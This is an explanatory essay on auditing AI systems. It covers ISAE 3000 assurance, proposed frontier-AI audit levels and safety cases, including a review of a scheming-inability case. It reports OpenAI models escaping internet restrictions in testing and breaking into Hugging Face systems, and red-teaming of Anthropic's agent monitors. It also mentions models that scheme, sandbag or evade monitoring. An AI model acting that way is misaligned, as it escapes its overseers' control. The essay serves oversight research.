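Most users can make little use of a test result, even a valid one with accurate error bars. A head of recruitment who received Yorke's question-by-question comparison of eight configurations would be little closer to deciding whether to buy the tool. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion instead of recalculating a company's revenue from its invoices, and some specialists think users of AI need the same kind of opinion.

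Publishing more data would be of limited help. A thorough audit of a screening tool could involve real CVs, which contain personal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of the most advanced models have good reasons to keep many safety details secret, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. For example, developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information, such as how much computing power a company uses, is commercially sensitive. An audit can also save money, because many buyers can rely on one examination instead of each paying for their own.

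This view has two versions. The accounting version applies an existing professional standard to specific claims about AI systems, and the frontier version would create a new kind of audit for the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Turning "the system is fair" into a claim someone can audit

The accounting version of this view relies on ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general assurance standard. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, adopted its text with some local additions as *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020).

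Besides the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users, the standard distinguishes two other roles. The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria and produces a result, and the engaging party hires the practitioner. For example, an employer worried about a CV-screening tool might hire an audit firm to check figures that a testing laboratory had produced for the vendor. But one company can hold several roles, and a vendor often builds the tool, measures it and hires the auditor.

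The standard also distinguishes what is measured from the result of measuring it. How the tool treats men and women is the "underlying subject matter", and a statement that it passes 40% of men and 35% of women is the "subject matter information". Auditors usually give their conclusion on the statement.

In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) suggests replacing the claim that a system is fair with the claim that it "produces demographically balanced selection rates within a defined tolerance", measured against a named standard. For the screening tool, an auditor could check a claim by the vendor that, on graduate applications to this employer from January to June, the tool passed women at no less than four fifths of the rate for men. The vendor might make the same claim for every ethnic group with at least 200 applicants, compared with the group that had the highest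 pass rate.

The auditor first has to check the criteria behind the claim against the five characteristics of suitable criteria.

- Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users decide. Pass rates help an employer that worries about discrimination, but they don't show whether the tool finds good staff.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. The vendor's claim leaves out age and disability.
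- Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results. Two auditors could disagree here unless the criteria say what to do with applicants who did not state their ethnicity.
- Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. If the vendor settled on four fifths after finding that its tool scored 0.82, the auditor should be suspicious.
- Understandable criteria produce information that the intended users can understand.

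The practitioner uses professional judgement to weigh these against one another, because they can conflict. For example, a claim that covered every group and exception would be more complete but harder to understand.

The choice of criteria can decide an audit's outcome. The imaginary tool with equal error rates passed 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 32 of 100 from the other, so the second group's pass rate was 64% of the first's. An auditor using an equal-error-rate criterion would correctly report success, while one using a four-fifths criterion would correctly report failure.

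ISAE 3000 gives some protection against convenient choices. Users must be able to see the criteria, and criteria written for one engagement are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report. The standard also suggests that an auditor reporting on only one part of a subject should consider whether the client has worse results elsewhere that it is not reporting. An auditor should ask this, for example, when a vendor wants assurance about its results by sex but reports nothing about age.

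### Four kinds of engagement

Under ISAE 3000, an engagement is either an attestation engagement, in which someone other than the auditor does the measuring, or a direct engagement, in which the auditor does it. Either type can give reasonable or limited assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up to suggest that the information is materially wrong.

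| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Attestation engagement** | The vendor calculates the pass rates. The auditor questions its staff, looks for implausible figures and checks a few. "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong." | The vendor calculates the pass rates. The auditor tests the records and, where necessary, the controls behind them. "In our opinion, the figures are correct in all material respects." |
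| **Direct engagement** | The auditor calculates the pass rates from a limited set of evidence. "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the tool missed the four-fifths threshold." | The auditor calculates the pass rates from enough evidence for a positive opinion. "In our opinion, the tool met the four-fifths threshold." |

An employer could easily misread an attestation report. The auditor could give a clean conclusion on figures showing that the tool passed women at half the rate of men, as long as the vendor had reported them accurately. The employer still has to read the figures as well as the conclusion.

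Limited assurance can mean anything from a "clearly more than inconsequential" increase in users' confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The report must therefore summarise the work and say that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given, though readers may not notice this.

The standard assigns no number to either level of assurance and says that the level cannot ordinarily be quantified. An auditor's opinion may draw on a 95% confidence interval, but it also draws on interviews, records and a judgement about whether the vendor's staff are honest and well informed. Nobody has a good formula for combining these.

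Auditors can also reach unfavorable conclusions. If the figures are materially wrong, the auditor must give either an adverse conclusion or a qualified one, which says that the figures are right "except for" some matter. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. A vendor that cannot produce enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

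### Is the framework already there?

Brown argues that the AI field keeps trying to reinvent things that accountants settled decades ago, including how to structure independence, what a report must contain and how to grade opinions. In Brown's view, testers produce evidence about a system, and assurance is a separate step in which an independent professional judges that evidence. Brown says the assurance standard ISAE 3000 already sets out how to do this, so the field should spend its time on the criteria. Brown's example is the EU's audits of large online platforms, whose designers had a structure ready in ISAE 3000 and modelled the audits on it, but did not have the criteria ready.

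Brown is the founder and chief executive of BABL AI, which sells technical audits under ISAE 3000 and certifies algorithm auditors, so the company would benefit if the field followed this advice. Brown's argument is still largely right about structure, and there is little reason to invent a new term for "qualified conclusion". Brown also concedes three gaps, and the strength of the argument depends on how serious they are.

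The biggest gap is the lack of agreed criteria for how AI systems behave. Brown treats this as missing content, but under ISAE 3000 it can also prevent an engagement from starting. A practitioner must establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting the work. If none exist and the client cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. On a strict reading, practitioners therefore cannot use the standard in some of the cases where people most want assurance, such as a general claim that a chatbot is safe.

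An auditor can get around this by narrowing the claim, because the standard allows a report on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect. But the employer who wanted to know whether the tool was fair then learns only that some pass rates were within a tolerance for six months.

To make audit criteria reusable, Kim and colleagues produced a rubric of good practice for each stage of a system's life, along with interview questions and a report template based on business accounting. They applied this framework to a tool that tags documents for a large company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the framework was usable in both organisations and picked up problems particular to each system. But because they applied it themselves, the trial provides little evidence on whether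 two unconnected auditors would agree, which reliable criteria require. They also assumed, without testing it, that good processes lead to good outcomes.

The second gap is that AI systems give varying outputs, while accounting standards were developed for things that stay fixed. Brown asks how many outputs make a sufficient sample and how an auditor should treat variation when deciding whether a figure is materially wrong. This seems more tractable than Brown suggests, at least for common errors. Suppose the vendor reports 90% accuracy on 400 CVs, and the auditor tests another 400 from the same population and gets 88%. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so the auditor has no good reason to call the vendor's figure wrong. Statistics cannot determine how large a difference would matter to the employer, but accountants routinely make such judgements. Rare and serious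 failures are harder to assess, because no affordable sample would be large enough to rule them out.

The last gap is a shortage of people who understand both assurance and AI. ISAE 3000 lets auditors bring in outside experts, but the auditor keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, so the partner in charge must know enough about the subject to accept that responsibility. Brown thinks these problems resemble the ones accountants solved when they moved into environmental and cyber security work. That may be right, but training enough people will take time, and AI systems are changing quickly.

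### Why audit the whole company?

The accounting version works best when a user wants to rely on a particular claim about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues start by asking more broadly whether a company that develops frontier AI is managing its risks properly. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Their auditors would have deep access to non-public information, and would use it to verify the company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

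They published the proposal in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder, AVERI's funders include staff at leading AI companies, as well as the AI Underwriting Company, which also employs two of the paper's authors. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not really trying to be the auditor itself, although it plans some pilots. Other co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and could expect more work if the proposal were widely adopted.

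The main reason to audit a whole company is to avoid an "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines part of the company, or a simplified picture of it, and treats the result as if it described the company's overall risk. Such an audit can mislead readers even if everything in it is true. Brundage and colleagues, who use the term, describe four ways this can happen.

An auditor might examine a company's well-behaved public chatbot and miss an internal model with much wider permissions, a problem called portfolio blindness. Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the company gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes which requests go to which model, so the audited setup is no longer the one in use.

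Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the job into small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. A company may also guard its public product well but fail to protect its trade secrets. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had praised.

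An incident later in 2026 supports the argument. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final model shortly before release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for a living and wants the deeper access it recommends, but the timing of the incident is hard to dispute.

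Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters because training a large model uses a great deal of computing power. A company that cannot account for its chips may have a model it has not told the auditor about, or may not know what its own staff are doing.

A practical argument also supports including governance. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain, while findings about governance last longest and cost the least. These are the researchers' ratings, not measurements, and a durable, inexpensive finding may not be very informative. They too regard model tests as the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities.

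### Four AI Assurance Levels

No auditor can examine everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how thorough an audit was. They describe their cost estimates as having "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration and cost | Access and methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Auditors query several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off. They run their own tests, read company documents and interview key staff. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
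| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; $1 million or more | Auditors get partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, and records of decisions and incidents. They repeat some company tests, interview staff across departments and check that the audited model is the deployed one. | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
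| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Auditors get full access to all models and may examine anything. They monitor systems automatically and review major decisions as the company makes them. | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

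The sample conclusions show how the levels differ. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is close to an accountant's limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that they reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. At AAL-3, the auditor could say that records of computing use rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor could confirm that a company kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous abilities, a conclusion that would hold even if the company had tried to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have arms control in mind here, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check on each other.

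At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. That is valuable, but it is only part of what makes a conclusion correct. Auditors at higher levels also use better tests, including checks for models that underperform on purpose, but they cannot validly measure scheming if researchers have no valid measure of it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 auditor with access to everything would have to allow for unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for aligning models.

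Even audits at the higher levels don't check whether the people involved understand what they are building. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive its authors know of, but notes that nobody had proposed auditing this understanding. As AI does more of the research at these companies, an auditor who interviews the staff may learn less from them.

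### What auditors have reached since January 2026

When the paper came out, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Fortune (2026) compared AAL-1 to the outside evaluations AI companies already used. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They were much less sure about the higher levels, but suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if serious investment began soon.

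Auditors have since gained deeper access, mostly for short periods. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

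Neither engagement fits the scale neatly. METR saw parts of Anthropic that an ordinary AAL-1 audit would not cover, but AAL-2 calls for months of work across several systems and departments. METR found real problems, so the pilot was clearly worth doing, but it does not support a conclusion about Anthropic as a whole. Drawing one from it would be an abstraction error.

Longer arrangements began in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This could meet the conditions for AAL-2 if it lasts and covers enough of the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's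 chief executive had promised. The forecast for AAL-2 therefore looks somewhat optimistic, perhaps by months rather than years. An Illinois law will add to demand by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it.

Some of the new work also resembles accounting. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them, then report publicly. This is close to an attestation engagement, although Apollo Research presents it as a design for assessing whether AI models are scheming against their developers.

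### Findings that expire

A financial audit looks back over a period that has ended, and so does an assurance engagement under ISAE 3000. The auditor must consider events up to the date of the report and respond to relevant facts that come to light afterwards, but has no duty to look for them. A conclusion about the screening tool's pass rates from January to June will therefore remain true even if a newer version is screening applications in November.

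Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and what kind of change would call for a new review. After such a change, the finding would lose its status or drop to a lower one until an auditor had reviewed it again. They would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with a deep review of governance once or twice a year, a new review after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes daily.

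This is one of the best ideas in the proposal, and it could also work for ordinary AI products. A vendor could attach a version number to the audit of its screening tool and tell customers when the audit no longer applied. But it is hard to decide which changes should count. Accountants have rough conventions for how large an error must be before it matters, but the AI field has not agreed on how much a model must change before an old finding no longer applies. Nobody could keep an audit current if every small update cancelled it, but a loose rule would let companies keep citing an audit after their system had changed a lot.

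The frontier proposal also describes a standard report. The report would state the scope and explain any exclusions, so that readers would learn if the company had refused access to something. It would also give the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind each, any reservations, and recommendations. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

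Others have asked for more openness. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the developer allowed to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would say whether any of the cuts mattered to the conclusions, which readers cannot judge without seeing the removed text. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and be free to say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.

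### What users learn and what they take on faith

Under the accounting version, the employer gets detailed information about a narrow matter. An ISAE 3000 report must identify the criteria and the level of assurance, explain who was responsible for what, summarise the work and give the conclusion. It must also describe any significant limits on the measurement and warn readers if the criteria suit only a special purpose. An employer who reads it carefully will know exactly what the auditor concluded about the pass rates.

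The employer must still trust that the auditor was competent and independent, and that the pass rates were the right thing to examine. The employer must also place some trust in the vendor. The auditor has to ask the vendor for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, and must compare such statements with the other evidence, but a vendor that lies carefully might still go undetected. The report also doesn't cover later versions of the system.

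The frontier version would cover a larger matter but give the public less detail. The summary of an AAL-2 audit would tell readers which risks the auditor had examined, how deeply, and what the auditor concluded about them. The evidence and much of the reasoning might be in a version that only the board and a regulator could read. To its credit, the scheme sets out unusually openly what must be taken on trust at each level. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company at its word. At AAL-2, the reader has to assume that the areas sampled were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving the auditor. Even at AAL-3, the reader has to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

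The frontier version also lacks adequate criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as an example of a clear conclusion, that an auditor might agree with a company that its models currently pose a low risk. An accountant would ask how "low" is defined, because without a definition from the company or a regulator, the statement would be about as auditable as "the system is fair". They accept that no sufficiently detailed and widely agreed criteria exist for frontier AI. Brown found the same gap in the accounting version, and deeper access does not fill it.

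A frontier audit would not answer the employer's question either. If the vendor had built its screening tool on a frontier model, an audit of the model's developer might reassure the employer about security or misuse, but it would not examine how the tool sorts applicants. Brundage and colleagues say that buyers would also need assessments of particular uses, and that an audit of a company further down the supply chain would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model too. The employer might therefore rely on two auditors, including one it did not know.

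In both versions, the employer does not see most of the auditor's reasoning. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor's private file to be clear enough for an experienced practitioner with no connection to the work to understand the evidence and the main judgements. The employer gets only a summary of the work and a conclusion, and cannot follow the argument from one to the other.

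## The view that evidence should be presented as a structured safety argument

Some specialists want developers to set out their full argument for a system's safety in a document called a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must argue that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A list of tests or proof that the developer followed good practice isn't sufficient unless the developer also explains why this means the system is safe enough.

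Suppose a pharmacy chain is considering a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The developer provides a high score on a medical exam, a clean report from a red team and a certificate for its quality management. All of these could be valid, and the chatbot could still tell a parent to give a small child an adult dose, because none of them covered children's doses. Someone has to reason from the results to the conclusion that the chatbot is safe enough, and if the developer doesn't write that reasoning down, nobody else can find the mistake in it. A safety case puts the evidence and its explanation in one document, so the developer has to address the information problem and the communication problem together.

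In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer such as an auditor examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. Everyone starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them that it is safe.

### The parts and how people draw them

The top claim is the conclusion the developer wants readers to accept, and the context sets out which system, users and conditions the claim covers. The developer splits the top claim into sub-claims, and keeps splitting those until each one is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test result, to support it directly. Assumptions are whatever the developer takes for granted in the argument.

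Defeaters are reasons the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles hold evidence. Parallelograms between them explain how the author divided each goal into sub-goals, and other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. The main elements of Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) are the three in its name, and authors often add a "side-claim" to say why a set of sub-claims is enough to establish the claim above it. Both approaches date from the 1990s, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). The choice between them matters much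 less than whether the author explains how the evidence supports the claims.

### A small case for a pharmacy chatbot

The pharmacy wants its chatbot to answer dosage questions about 20 medicines that adults can buy without a prescription. The developer's top claim is that, in this use, the chatbot gives dangerous dosage advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about doses. Advice is dangerous if it would lead the customer to exceed a safe dose. The context specifies the model version, the developer's instructions to it, the website and the leaflets for the 20 medicines.

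| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| When adults ask about the 20 medicines for themselves, fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain dangerous advice | 3,000 test conversations based on real questions to the chain's pharmacists. Two pharmacists checked every answer against the leaflet and found no dangerous ones. | Customers may leave out details online that a pharmacist would have asked for |
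| In all other dosage conversations, such as those about children, pregnancy or prescription medicines, the rate is also below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 test conversations of this kind. The chatbot gave no doses and sent every customer to a pharmacist. | A parent mentions a child at the start and asks about the dose ten messages later |
| The chatbot on the website behaves like the one the developer tested | Release records, a fixed model version and a daily check for changed leaflets | The company that supplies the underlying model alters it without telling anyone |

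Every dosage conversation falls into one of the first two rows. The side-claim is that if the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in both rows, it is below 1 in 1,000 overall, whatever the mix of customers. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 conversations without a failure are enough for each row, if they are independent and representative.

A reviewer reading the case thinks of a customer with a cold who asks how much paracetamol she can take. The chatbot gives the dose in the leaflet, but she is also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, so her total is too high. The pharmacists who graded the tests compared each answer with the leaflet dose for the medicine the customer asked about, so they would have marked this one as safe. The 3,000 clean results therefore don't support the first sub-claim, and more tests graded the same way wouldn't either. The developer could make the chatbot ask what else the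 customer is taking, then run and grade the tests again. Or it could limit the claim to people who take nothing else, which would make the chatbot less useful to the pharmacy.

The pharmacy might also object to the top claim. If customers have 200,000 conversations about doses each year, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 allows nearly 200 dangerous answers. The developer needs an argument that this is acceptable, perhaps based on how often staff at the counter make the same mistakes.

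### Adding up confidence

Suppose the reviewer ends up 95% sure of each sub-claim, and the top claim is true exactly when all three are. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, sure of the top claim. If they are not independent, the right confidence depends on how much the doubts overlap. It can be as low as 85%, when the doubts don't overlap at all and add up to 15%, or as high as 95%, when they overlap completely.

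Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both the multiplication and the worst-case sum on part of a case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days: one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for switching the model off. They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to these three steps, and further probabilities to the four side-claims supporting the argument. Multiplication gave about 20%. The worst-case sum was below zero, so they rounded it up to zero. To be 95% sure of the whole fragment, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of its seven parts, and the fragment was only a small piece of a full case.

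Reviewers have good reasons to distrust such sums. The same team and budget might support both detection and shutdown, in which case the steps aren't independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, though the worst-case sum doesn't need it. Thorough arguments also score worse, because an author who breaks one vague claim into ten careful steps has ten doubts to add up instead of one. Authors can adjust the result upwards to compensate, but then it depends on their judgement of how much to adjust.

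Simple multiplication also ignores the value of backups. If the pharmacy's developer added a separate filter that blocked any dose above the leaflet's maximum, and the filter tended to fail for different reasons from the chatbot, the reviewer should become more confident. A formula that treats every claim as necessary would instead lower the overall confidence, because the filter might fail.

The worst problem is with the inputs, because no test supplies the reviewer's 95%, which has to account for bad grading and unrepresentative questions as well as luck in sampling. Before someone thought of the cold remedy, a reviewer might have sincerely assigned 95% to a sub-claim with almost no support.

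One alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 8|10 when the author has resolved eight out of ten known defeaters. The score doesn't measure how much each defeater matters, and a lazy author who thought of only two and resolved both would get 2|2. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a widely cited method for writing safety cases, argue that nobody can reduce confidence to one measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The arithmetic is still useful for finding the weakest part of a case and as a warning about long chains of fairly likely claims, but it is not a good basis for a pass mark.

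### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In many industries, safety had meant obeying design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow every rule without asking whether its plant was safe as a whole. Safety cases later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

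The UK AI Security Institute took up the idea for AI in August 2024, in *Safety cases at AISI*. It expected cases to combine several kinds of evidence, including mathematical arguments and the failure of a well-motivated red team to break the safeguards. Three months later, it worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a template by Goemans and colleagues, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The template is for an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that a model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to use it for that purpose. Goemans and colleagues expected early cases to be imperfect, but thought they would still show exactly where people disagreed.

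The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues has an ambitious objective, which is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million. Nobody could test that directly, so the developer instead tries to show that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, called "red lines". *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) adds reusable patterns for difficult situations, such as evaluating a system when nobody knows the right answers.

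Feakins and colleagues, who are traditional safety engineers, think much of this work uses the name without the method. They point out that the cyber template claims there is no risk from new kinds of attack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. Their larger complaint is that AI developers wait until a model is finished, look for problems and call it safe if they don't find any. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. This criticism is fair, but AI developers can't simply copy the engineers. As Buhl and colleagues admit, nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous AI systems, so for now developers will have to rely on test results more than engineers do for an engine.

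### What Google and Anthropic have done

Google has made the clearest promise to prepare safety cases. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February 2025 that it would prepare one when a model reached a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. In September, it extended this promise to some large internal deployments. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an internal governance body must review the safety case and find the remaining risk acceptable before such a model is released. Models that reach only a lower "tracked" level get a risk assessment, but Google does not promise a safety case for them.

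Anthropic has moved away from a similar promise. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, admitted that it was becoming hard to be sure, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still recommends that all developers of dangerous models make "a strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic does not promise to do this on its own. It does promise Risk Reports every three to six months explaining its reasoning about each threat. These contain much of what a safety case would, but Anthropic can conclude that the risk is significant and still go ahead if it thinks the benefits are worth it.

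Google DeepMind has also published a safety case, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. Its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The first branch of the argument is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm. The second is that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

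A team of six outsiders led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months reviewing this argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no definition of "severe harm" in the case. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

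The reviewers' most interesting objection was to the claim that causing severe harm requires stealth. The safety case assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing such harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. CrowdStrike's faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad code release. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and accidents are imperfect evidence about sabotage, but the CrowdStrike failure shows that one badly checked change can do enormous damage.

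The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have had some of the missing material. They rightly praised the company for publishing, since they could challenge the assumption about stealth only because Phuong and colleagues had written it down.

### Keeping a case current

Safety engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. This is harder for AI, partly because developers are trying to build the capabilities that some safety cases assume a system lacks. For example, an assistant needs to understand its situation better to be more useful, but the argument that it is unable to cause harm may depend on that understanding being limited. The reviewers therefore wanted Google DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate its case.

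Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a built-in margin, which they suggest should allow for a year of improvements in prompting and connecting the model to tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model goes beyond either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Google says it may update its cases after monitoring a model in use, and will send material changes back for internal review. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Both companies leave themselves considerable room to decide what counts as a significant change.

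### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* attributes these failures to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. The people writing the safety case had decided on their conclusion before they started and treated the work as paperwork.

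Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is among the critics who warn that safety cases can give false assurance. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. An AI company with a launch date has the same temptation. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would rather they concentrated on collecting evidence.

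Haddon-Cave still saw value in safety arguments, and thought the Nimrod case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. His remedy was a shorter "Risk Case". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that it would be easy to understand and "home-grown", among other things. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

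In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose countering confirmation bias by making people look for defeaters and write counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. Barrett's team did this with the Gemini case, following Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe. This seems a better remedy than hiring an independent adviser, because the Nimrod team had one and still fell into confirmation bias. Someone has to try to refute the argument, and the developer has to be willing to delay a launch if they succeed.

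### Whether safety cases improve decisions

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Serious accidents are rare and have many causes, so researchers can't easily compare industries that use safety cases with those that don't. Practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but many of them write safety cases for a living, and the people who wrote the flawed Nimrod safety case presumably thought it was adequate.

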